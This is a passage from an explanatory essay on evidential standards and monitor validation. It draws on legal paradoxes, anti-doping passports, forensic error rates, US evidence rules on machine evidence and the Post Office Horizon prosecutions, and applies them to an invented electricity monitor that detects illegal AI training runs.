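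Inspectors may have no reason to keep inspecting a state that complies. In one version of Avenhaus's model, the false-alarm rate is fixed and the inspector chooses only whether to inspect. No stable outcome has the state always complying, because inspecting a compliant state produces only false alarms, so the inspector would give up and the state would then cheat. In another version, the inspector always inspects, and it chooses and credibly announces the false-alarm rate. Tolerating more false alarms catches more cheating, and the inspector's best choice is the lowest rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this kind of public commitment "leadership" and argue that it suits inspections naturally.

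### Is a high probability enough?

Many philosophers and lawyers think that a penalty needs something more than a high probability. Their favourite example is a rodeo that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined in 1977. It has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. There were no paper tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. Any given spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, with a probability of 50.1 percent. Yet it seems absurd that the organisers could sue a spectator on that basis and win, because they could then win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

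The result is still absurd when the margin is wide. In Charles Nesson's version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while one stands aside. Any given prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, well past the 85 percent threshold, but few people would convict him on that probability alone.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the attendance figures are not enough because they have no causal link to what the accused in particular did. A witness's report of seeing him climb the fence does have that link, because his climbing it caused the report.

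David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher objected in 2012 that the attendance evidence isn't sensitive to the truth. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. This matters in practice, they argued, because a court that relies on insensitive evidence gives people no reason to obey the law. The deterrence condition leads to the same conclusion, because if the organisers can sue every spectator, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100 percent, and nobody has a reason to buy a ticket.

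Martin Smith thinks a conviction requires evidence that gives the claim of guilt "normic support". Evidence gives a claim this support when the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If the witness is wrong, something must explain why, such as bad light, a grudge or a lookalike. If the man turns out to be one of the 499 who paid, nothing needs explaining, because 499 people did pay.

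Some people who hold that legal proof is a matter of probability reply that our reaction to the rodeo is a prejudice. Eyewitnesses and fingerprint examiners are often wrong, they argue, and a court that trusts an unreliable witness over a reliable statistic will make more mistakes. They also point out that all evidence relies on generalisations to some extent, since we believe the witness on the fence because witnesses of that kind are usually right.

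A milder reply is that the probability is lower than it looks, because a claimant who offers only a statistic has probably failed to look for better evidence. This reply works when someone is at fault for the lack of evidence, but Cohen's and Nesson's cases are set up so that no further evidence exists.

The probabilists' best example comes from American appeal courts, some of which have upheld convictions that rested solely on a DNA match from a database search. In a Missouri case in 2008, Judge Hardwick held that such a match is enough if the chance that somebody else left the DNA is one in a quintillion. Probabilists argue that if a court can imprison someone on a statistic alone, the only objection to holding the gatecrasher liable is that a probability of 50.1 percent is too low.

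The argument is weaker than it seems, because a DNA match has the features that Thomson, Enoch and colleagues ask for. A person's body leaves the trace and would not have left it if he hadn't been there. Hardwick also required the DNA to be in a place, quantity and form that didn't fit casual contact, which connects the trace to the crime. The Missouri ruling is a bigger problem for Smith, who treats database matches as equivalent to bare statistics. His view implies that courts should not convict on them, however small the chance of a coincidence.

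### Alarms about a type of party and alarms about an act

The argument about incentives is the most useful one for monitors because it doesn't depend on intuitions about the rodeo example. Suppose software flags data centres whose owners bought their chips through shell companies, and 90 percent of such owners are in breach. That is above the threshold for an irreversible penalty. But an owner that bought chips this way last year will set off the alarm whether or not it trains anything illegal this year. For that owner, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100 percent, so a penalty based on the alarm gives it no reason to comply.

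The rates measured over all owners would hide this. Owners with shell companies cheat more than others, so the software's overall detection rate is higher than its overall false-alarm rate. The alarm is therefore evidence of a breach, but an owner can't avoid setting it off by behaving well.

An electricity meter works differently, since a training run draws power and the owner can keep the reading down by not doing one. The reading is a trace of an act, causally linked to it in Thomson's sense. Its sensitivity depends on what else the owner does. An owner who regularly runs big weather simulations would have produced much the same reading without any training. On Smith's account, too, the reading gives little normic support until inspectors have ruled out the simulations, because that owner's innocence would need no special explanation.

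Many monitors combine facts about who the owner is with other evidence in a single score. Operators should also report what the score would have been without those facts. If the alarm disappears without them, it is a reason to inspect that owner before others but a poor reason to punish the owner. An inspection or a short pause doesn't blame anyone, so the objections to relying on statistics alone are much weaker. The decision can then depend mostly on whether the alarm is likely enough to be correct, given the harm of acting on a false alarm and the harm of ignoring a true one.

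A tribunal should discount inspectors' statistics if the inspectors could have re-run a sample of the owner's work but didn't. If the owner refused to allow the re-run, the discount should be smaller or disappear, because the owner is responsible for the thin evidence.

### A working system: the Athlete Biological Passport

Anti-doping authorities already use a staged process of this kind. With the Athlete Biological Passport, they track an athlete's blood and other biological markers over time for changes that doping would cause, rather than testing for a drug. According to *Introduction to the Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)*, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) introduced the blood version in 2009. The latest rules are in WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* (2025), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

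The process starts with software that predicts the range in which an athlete's next result should fall if nothing is wrong. It flags any result outside the 99 percent range, which gives it a specificity of 99 percent, or a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. WADA says a flag means there is a "1:100 chance or less that this result is due to normal physiological variation". This is the prosecutor's fallacy, because the chance that a flagged result is normal could be much higher. If the tests are independent, a clean athlete has about a 10 percent chance of at least one flag on a given marker over ten tests.

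A flag leads to review by an expert rather than to a penalty. The expert, who doesn't know the athlete's name, compares how likely the results are under doping with how likely they are under normal physiology or illness, in effect estimating a likelihood ratio. The expert can then judge the results "normal", "suspicious", "likely doping" or "likely medical condition". An opinion of "suspicious" leads to more tests, and "likely medical condition" can lead to a health warning to the athlete.

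If the first expert's opinion is "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without seeing that opinion. The case goes forward only if all three say "likely doping". If only two do, the three experts confer, and if they still aren't unanimous, the authorities can keep testing or gather other evidence. Keeping the experts apart at first stops them from copying each other, but a laboratory error could still mislead all three because they read the same blood values. They therefore also get a file documenting the case before they write a joint report, and any of them can still change their mind.

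The athlete normally hears about the case only then, receives the file and the joint report, and may offer an explanation, such as an illness or a stay at altitude. The experts must reconsider even if the athlete says nothing, and a charge follows only if they are still unanimous. A charge brings a mandatory provisional suspension before any hearing. The athlete never sees the experts' initial comments, which WADA bars from legal proceedings because it considers them informal and often based on incomplete information. Barring them helps the prosecution if one of the experts began with doubts.

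At the hearing, the authorities must prove doping to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel. Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, this standard is higher than the balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and panels must bear in mind how serious the allegation is. The standard has no official percentage, but about 85 percent would fit.

Contested passport cases have ended in both bans and acquittals. The British cyclist Jonathan Tiernan-Locke blamed an abnormal sample from 2012 on dehydration after a night of heavy drinking. A tribunal rejected his explanation in 2014 and banned him for two years. A Czech arbitration panel cleared the Czech cyclist Roman Kreuziger the same year. Cycling's world federation and WADA appealed, but dropped the case in 2015 before a hearing.

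Under the new rules, an acquitted athlete starts again with an empty passport and a new number. Experts see the old data only if three of them unanimously conclude "likely doping" from the new passport, so the old suspicion can't reduce the evidence needed to raise a new one.

The passport meets most of the objections to bare statistics because it mainly compares athletes with their own past results, which they can influence by not doping. Its weakness as a model for AI is that it is slow. Even if everyone keeps to the recommended times, the reviews and the joint report take about two months, and the thirty-day training run in the invented case would be finished long before then. WADA has the same problem with athletes who are about to compete, and it lets the authorities impose an optional suspension before the review is complete. Inspectors of data centres would need a similar power to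 order a pause, with a threshold of proof low enough that they could use it while the chips are still running.

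## How to show that a monitor is reliable

The calculations so far assumed that the monitor has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Somebody has to measure those rates through validation, which means testing the monitor under the conditions of use on cases whose true answers the testers know. A party that contests an alarm will want to know who did the testing, on which cases, and whether those cases resembled its own.

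### Choosing the claim and the cases

The testers should first write down exactly what the monitor is supposed to detect. For the electricity monitor in the invented case, a testable version would be that, given thirty days of readings from a data centre with 500 to 5,000 H100 chips, the software can tell whether the chips did more than 10²⁴ FLOP of AI training. This sets the operating range and defines what counts as a mistake. "Illegal training" wouldn't work as a definition, because a meter can't detect illegality. The testers should fix the alarm threshold at the same time, since anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can pick the one that happened to do best.

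Testers then need cases with known answers, which they can stage or collect from past investigations. Past cases are more realistic, but investigators mostly looked into parties that already seemed suspicious, and may have reached the wrong answer about some of them. Staged cases have certain answers but can be very expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for thirty days costs about $1.4 million, so sixty staged breaches would cost about $86 million. Testers will probably stage shorter runs and extrapolate. That may be reasonable, but they should say that their claim about thirty-day runs rests partly on an assumption.

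Innocent test cases are easier to obtain than guilty ones, but the measured false-alarm rate depends on the proportion of each kind of innocent case. Suppose, as before, that the monitor flags 10 percent of innocent owners who run weather simulations and 0.5 percent of all other innocent owners. If simulations make up 5 percent of the innocent test cases, the measured false-alarm rate is about 1 percent. In a region where half the data centres run simulations, the same monitor would flag more than 5 percent of innocent owners. The testers should therefore include many innocent cases that look guilty and report the false-alarm rate for each kind separately.

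### Blind tests in realistic conditions

The people who operate the monitor during the test shouldn't know which cases are breaches, and ideally shouldn't know that a test is under way. This matters even for an automated system, because people prepare its inputs and review its output.

What fingerprint examiners are told about a case can change how they judge the same prints. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI matched a print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and jailed him for two weeks. Spanish police then matched the print to somebody else. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports an experiment on five experienced examiners. Each examiner received a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match years earlier, but was told that it was the mistaken Mayfield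 match. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one kept the original answer. Five people is a tiny sample.

Testing a monitor under realistic conditions matters as much as testing it blind. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from the company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the software against the records of 38,455 stays at one hospital system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). It missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 percent of all stays. It scored 0.63 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

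### What a clean record proves

Suppose the electricity monitor raises no false alarms in 300 innocent trials. Its vendor will want to advertise a false-alarm rate of zero. But a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of p gets through n independent innocent trials without a false alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which can be quite high when p is small. The usual upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

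(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier figures for random audits follow from it. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 300 trials, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1 percent, but the test can't support a stronger claim. One false alarm in the 300 trials would raise the 1 percent limit to about 1.6 percent.

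The same caution applies to detection. If the monitor catches 57 of 60 staged breaches, the observed detection rate is 95 percent, but the lower limit is about 88 percent. With this lower limit and the upper limit for false alarms, the likelihood ratio is about 88. If 1 party in 1,000 is in breach, an alarm then means an 8 percent chance of a breach. The observed rates, 95 percent detection and no false alarms, would give an infinite ratio, so one alarm would prove a breach.

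The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are thirty monthly readings from each of ten data centres, a quirk of one building could affect all thirty of its readings. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per site and ρ is the correlation between results at the same site. Vendors who report only the number of readings omit this correction. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 7 percent.

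### Opponents and updates

Random trials are weak evidence of how well a monitor works against a party that is trying to fool it. Suppose each disguise for a training run has a 1 percent chance of getting past the software. If a cheat has a private copy of the software and can try 300 different disguises on it, the chance that at least one works is 95 percent. A detection rate of 99 percent may therefore offer almost no protection against a patient opponent.

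Testers need to hire people to attack the monitor. Some should try to evade it, for example by splitting a run between several data centres or mixing it with ordinary work. Others should try to trigger false alarms. A rival could rent chips in somebody else's data centre and run a legal job that draws power in the same pattern as a forbidden one. An owner might also cause false alarms on purpose so that inspectors stop believing the monitor. The results of these attacks can't be converted into an error rate, so testers should describe the attempt instead, such as "four engineers with the design documents failed to evade it in three months".

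After any change to the monitor's software, the old error rates may no longer apply. Repeating every trial after every update would be too expensive, but testers can run the old and new versions on the same past readings and count how often they disagree. The new false-alarm rate can't exceed the old one by more than the share of innocent cases on which the two versions disagree. If they agree on all of 3,000 independent innocent cases, that share is probably below 0.1 percent. Testers should investigate any cases where the versions disagree, as well as any change outside the software, such as a new type of chip. Operators should also record the version number with each alarm so that people can later tell which test results apply to it.

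### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

American judges have been deciding for a century how much of this work a party must show before a jury may hear the result. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted to introduce the results of a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court ruled them inadmissible because the test had not yet gained "general acceptance" in its field. The Frye standard is easy for a judge to apply, and some states, including California and New York, still use a version of it. But the outcome depends on whom the judge counts as part of the field, and a lie detector is more likely to pass if only its operators count.

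In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in the federal courts. It told judges to assess an expert's reasoning themselves and suggested that they consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether any standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. Judges may weigh these factors flexibly, so they can still admit a method with no published error rate.

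Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires that an expert's evidence help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. That was already the law, but many courts had treated the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, according to Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). By contrast, the traditional English presumption that a computer was working properly puts the burden on the party contesting the computer's evidence.

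Evidence that passes Rule 702 is admissible, so the jury may hear it, but it may not be enough to win. A judge could reasonably accept the error rates of the monitor in the worked example and admit its alarm, even though the alarm would have only a 9 percent chance of being right. In Rule 702, "more likely than not" describes the judge's confidence in the method. Someone still has to decide whether there was a breach, using the rest of the evidence and the applicable standard of proof.

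### A valid method and a valid result

The last two requirements of Rule 702 separate the quality of a method from the quality of its use. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) built its report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* around this distinction. A method has "foundational validity" if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at a level suited to its purpose. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner can carry it out reliably and did so in the case at hand.

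For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST thought that foundational validity could come only from black-box studies. In such a study, researchers give many examiners samples with known answers and count the mistakes, without asking how the examiners reach their decisions. PCAST found two good studies of fingerprints, one of them by the FBI and the other by the police laboratory in Miami-Dade County, Florida:

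| Study | False matches among conclusive comparisons | Observed rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without possible clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison is a valid method whose false-match rate is much higher than most jurors probably expect. The two laboratories' error rates differ so much that a single rate for fingerprinting means little unless it specifies who did the comparing. Clerical errors should count, because a false match harms an innocent defendant even if the examiner only ticked the wrong box. The figures leave out comparisons that the examiners called inconclusive. A monitor's vendor could use the same convention to hide how rarely its system reaches a conclusion, so testers should report inconclusive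 results separately.

The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility, and many forensic scientists thought that the report dismissed too much other research. Their objection has some force for a method with a well-understood physical basis, but less for software that nobody can explain, because a count of its mistakes may be the only available evidence of its reliability.

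The Mayfield case shows why a good black-box result doesn't establish validity as applied. The FBI's examiners used a valid method, but the print was poor and, according to the Justice Department's inspector general, they began to see features in it that they had found in Mayfield's. The equivalent for the electricity monitor would be an engineer entering a count of 1,000 chips into well-tested software when the building has 800. No validation study would reveal that mistake. The inspectors have to show that they installed and configured the monitor as the testers did, and that this data centre falls within the monitor's operating range.

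### Two programs, one DNA sample

When a sample contains DNA from several people, laboratories use software to estimate how strongly it supports the claim that a given person contributed. William Thompson, in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023), described a federal criminal case in which two leading programs analysed the same sample. Both results favoured the defendant. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times as probable if he had not contributed as if he had. TrueAllele's figure for the same ratio was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

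The two results differ by a factor of at least 50,000. If the other evidence had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favor of his being a contributor, the probability that he was one would be about 98 percent after STRmix's result and less than 0.1 percent after TrueAllele's.

Thompson traced the gap between the programs' ratios to small modelling choices, such as how faint a signal must be before the program ignores it and how much of the DNA each person was assumed to have contributed. TrueAllele also used an ad hoc procedure for parts of the sample. These differences don't prove which program was wrong, and there may be no single correct ratio, because each ratio depends on a model of how DNA degrades and how laboratories copy it.

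Testers can check whether a program's ratios behave as they should. If the ratios are sound, a true contributor should get a ratio of 24 or more against his having contributed in at most 1 sample in 24, and a ratio of 1.2 million or more in at most 1 in 1.2 million. By the rule of three, 72 trials with known contributors would support the first claim if none produced such a ratio. Supporting the second would take 3.6 million laboratory samples, which is too many to prepare. A ratio that large therefore rests mostly on the program's model rather than on tests. A monitor's report of "a million to one" deserves suspicion for the same reason, unless its operators can point to tests on that scale.

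The case also shows why each program needs its own validation. A court that asks only whether scientists accept this kind of software would admit both programs, even though they can give very different results for the same sample. A validation study supports only the program it tested, on samples of similar quality. PCAST had already warned about this in 2016, when it accepted such programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA.

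### Machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, but a prosecutor might instead call a technician who, in Furman's phrase, "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition system and doesn't know how it works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), says no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

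In August 2025, the evidence committee tried to close this gap by releasing a proposed Rule 707 for comment. If a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, the evidence would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 whenever the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The committee considered it "critical" to hold machines to the same standards as human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025).

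The proposed rule drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers supported it because AI output often works like expert testimony (ACTL). Others doubted that there was a problem to solve. One witness searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026), but the search covered only reported attempts involving generative AI. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that machine evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases.

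Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the exemption for simple instruments didn't fix that. The trial lawyers' group AAJ (2026) objected that the committee's examples included a mercury thermometer, which isn't a machine and has little in common with a Google Maps result. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the rule's goals but argued that its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A party that reads the rule as an official way to introduce evidence without an expert might well use it.

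In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft that addresses several of these objections. It applies to "artificial intelligence", defined roughly as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition would probably cover the software that estimates computing from electricity readings, but not the meter itself. The party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice and must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The judge may rely on other proof only in "exceptional circumstances".

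The draft note to judges lists what they should consider, and much of it is ordinary validation. The list includes whether the training data were representative of the people involved and whether anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. It also covers whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the other side has received enough information about how the system works. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it leaves out two things that matter for monitors, which are tests against people trying to fool the system and retesting after an update.

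On 7 May the evidence committee decided not to publish the redraft for more comments until technology experts had reviewed it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. In September the judiciary's main rules committee submitted one change to the evidence rules for approval, on the use of old convictions against witnesses (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026)). The evidence committee met the experts in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026)). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in the autumn that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of late 2026 there is no Rule 707, and federal judges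 must handle machine evidence under the older rules.

Bellin would abandon Rule 707 and extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them, to cover what an AI told them. Judges would then use the existing exceptions to separate good AI evidence from bad. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's idea works well for the officer and ChatGPT. It seems less useful for a well-tested monitor, because a judge deciding whether to make an exception would still have to ask how well the monitor performed in tests.

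### Does a well-tested monitor need an expert?

Suppose independent testers have run the electricity monitor through thousands of blind trials and found very few errors. One argument against also requiring an expert is that the expert may have nothing useful to explain. If the software is a neural network, perhaps nobody knows why it flagged this data centre. PCAST was willing to accept fingerprint examiners based on black-box studies, although they can't fully explain their judgements either, and it seems odd to hold a machine with a better record to a stricter rule. Experts are also expensive, so the requirement would most hurt poor defendants who wanted to use AI evidence to show their innocence. If the software is proprietary, the only available expert may work for the vendor.

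The opposing argument is that an error rate is an average over the test cases, so somebody has to connect it to the case at hand. A witness, unlike a validation report, can be asked how many of the test sites ran weather simulations or whether the vendor has updated the software since. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, raises a related worry about whether the other side can properly test admitted evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The May redraft ordinarily requires an expert to persuade the judge, but the note accepts that the party offering the output could then present it to the jury without one, and suggests that the judge warn jurors that machines make mistakes.

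The second argument is stronger, but it supports a different requirement from the one in the redraft. An expert who "explains" a neural network may only lend it authority. A more useful witness knows how the testers validated the monitor and has checked whether the accused's case falls within the tested range. The draft note comes close to this when it says that validation studies showing a low error rate, presented through an expert, can make up for the lack of an explanation of how the system works.

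The more severe the action, the more important it is that the party contesting the alarm can question a witness about the monitor's tests. For a short pause on a data centre's chips, a written validation report and a configuration check should normally be enough, since waiting for a witness could take longer than the training run. Before anyone destroys the chips, the owner should be able to question a person who can answer for the monitor's tests.

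## What the accused must be able to examine

Questioning a witness about a monitor doesn't help the accused much without records to base the questions on. In October 2010, Seema Misra, who ran a post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, stood trial for stealing £74,609 from it. The case rested on Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu had built for the Post Office. Misra had a lawyer and a computing expert, and a Fujitsu engineer answered questions about the software in court. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison. Horizon had bugs that could create shortfalls, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held records of them that the defence had not seen.

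### How a shortfall became a charge

Subpostmasters like Misra ran their branches as self-employed agents. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the difference was a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded the money. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster had to declare the branch's accounts before trading could continue. Some who could neither pay nor explain the shortfall declared cash they didn't have so that they could open the next morning. This was false accounting, a crime in itself. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, often charged theft as well and then dropped that charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting.

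A shortfall was in effect an alarm. To prove theft, the Post Office should have shown that money was really missing, that someone had stolen it, and that the thief was the subpostmaster. The false declaration let it secure a conviction without showing any of this.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years, a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. A prosecutor that saw such a rise after installing new software had good reason to test the software. Individual subpostmasters couldn't see the pattern, and many recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble.

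### A presumption that few could rebut

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred computer records from criminal trials unless the party using them showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office told an official consultation this requirement was "somewhat onerous". The Law Commission, which reviews English law, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section.

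Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the accused shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it was working, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

*Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) points out that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice when the accused cannot realistically rebut it. A subpostmaster could see only what her own terminal showed. The detailed transaction records were on Fujitsu's systems, and Fujitsu charged the Post Office for retrieving them beyond a yearly quota, which discouraged investigators from asking. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors. A defendant who wanted the relevant entries had to say which fault she suspected, but she needed the log to find out which faults existed.

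Some lawyers think the presumption gets too much of the blame. An article in The Justice Gap argues that making evidence admissible doesn't prove it accurate, and asks why defence lawyers failed to challenge it. Regardless of the presumption, the Post Office also had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and it broke that duty.

Section 69 was a weak protection anyway. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills because she was familiar with how they worked. The Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, using figures from an earlier program called Capture. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, says that program was faulty too. In March 2026 he told the House of Lords that the first Capture case was going to the Court of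 Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

### How the convictions were undone

Only a lawsuit by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, got the error log out of Fujitsu. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Remote access mattered to anyone who accepted that the accounts were wrong but denied being responsible.

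In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made fair trials impossible. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024. The government accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people along with the innocent people convicted on bad evidence, because separating the two groups would have taken years.

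The statute left out prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits. The department's reviews of about 100 cases were still behind schedule in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. It would exclude material that a device merely records, which it said includes breathalyser readouts. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a team of academics who study AI in criminal justice, suggested three tiers of scrutiny based on the system's complexity and wanted to move the burden to the prosecution.

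A year later the government was still considering the responses. In February 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to force a decision by proposing an amendment to a bill that would bring back section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but said that such a broad rule could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would cover text messages and medical records as well as accounting software (Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*).

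The version they proposed in March would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. For other computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the minister's objection, since few defendants dispute the contents of a text message. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their courts still function (Parallel Parliament). The amendment's supporters withdrew it because the minister planned to act through court rules instead.

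In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes to those rules for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also warn of "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The drafts are meant to make parties comply with existing conditions on hearsay and computer evidence, so they would not remove the presumption. The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, made in June, left the hearsay rules unchanged.

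A better solution is the two-stage disclosure that Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021) propose. The party relying on the computer would first hand over records that any competent operator keeps, such as known errors, security audits and changes to the system. If those records gave cause for concern, that party would also have to prove that the problems hadn't affected the evidence. The accused would see the list of known bugs before having to suggest what went wrong, and most cases would end after the first stage.

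### What a challenge needs

What the accused should see depends on which of the four claims they deny. For the invented data centre, whose electricity monitor reported an illegal training run, the main items are these:

| What the owner examines | Denials it helps with | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw meter readings | There was no signal | A faulty meter, or a gap that the software filled in |
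| Access and change logs, with proof that they are unaltered | There was no signal, or somebody else did it | An edited reading, or a login by a customer |
| Software version and known faults | There was no signal, or it had an innocent cause | A bug that double-counts some chips |
| Validation reports | It had an innocent cause | That testers never tried weather simulations |
| Source code (the program as its authors wrote it) | It had an innocent cause, or the rules permit it | That the program applies the wrong limit |
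| A chance to rerun the analysis | It had an innocent cause | That the alarm depends on one assumption |

Rerunning the analysis may be the quickest way to resolve the dispute. If the owner can change the assumed efficiency of 50 percent, it will find that the alarm disappears below 39 percent. The parties can then stop arguing about the software and look for evidence of how efficient the engineers were.

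Altered records can make an innocent person look guilty. Marshall and colleagues describe the prosecution of two Welsh nurses whose handwritten notes listed blood tests that were missing from the hospital's database. Prosecutors concluded that the nurses had made up the tests. The case collapsed after it emerged that an engineer from the testing device's manufacturer had deleted records.

Operators can guard against later changes to a reading with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the operator gives the hash to an outsider as soon as the meter takes the reading, the owner can later check that the file is the same. But this check can't detect a wrong reading from a broken meter, because it shows only that nobody changed the reading afterwards.

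The accused should also learn how many other people have disputed similar alarms, and what happened to them. That information might have helped the subpostmasters more than the source code, and it would have been much easier to provide.

### New Jersey opens the source code

In *State v. Chun* (2008), drivers accused of drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine. Two firms reviewed its source code. The drivers' firm reported thousands of potential errors and said the code didn't meet industry standards, while the manufacturer's firm considered it reliable. The state's Supreme Court found the machine reliable overall but ordered changes, including a fix for a programming error that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. An ordinary test needs only two samples, so the error could easily have gone unnoticed in routine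 use.

The court also required prosecutors to give drivers a set of calibration and maintenance documents for the machine. Most drivers will find these more useful than the code, because they show whether that particular machine was working. The case casts doubt on the English ministry's proposal to treat breathalyser readouts as mere recordings, since software produces the number.

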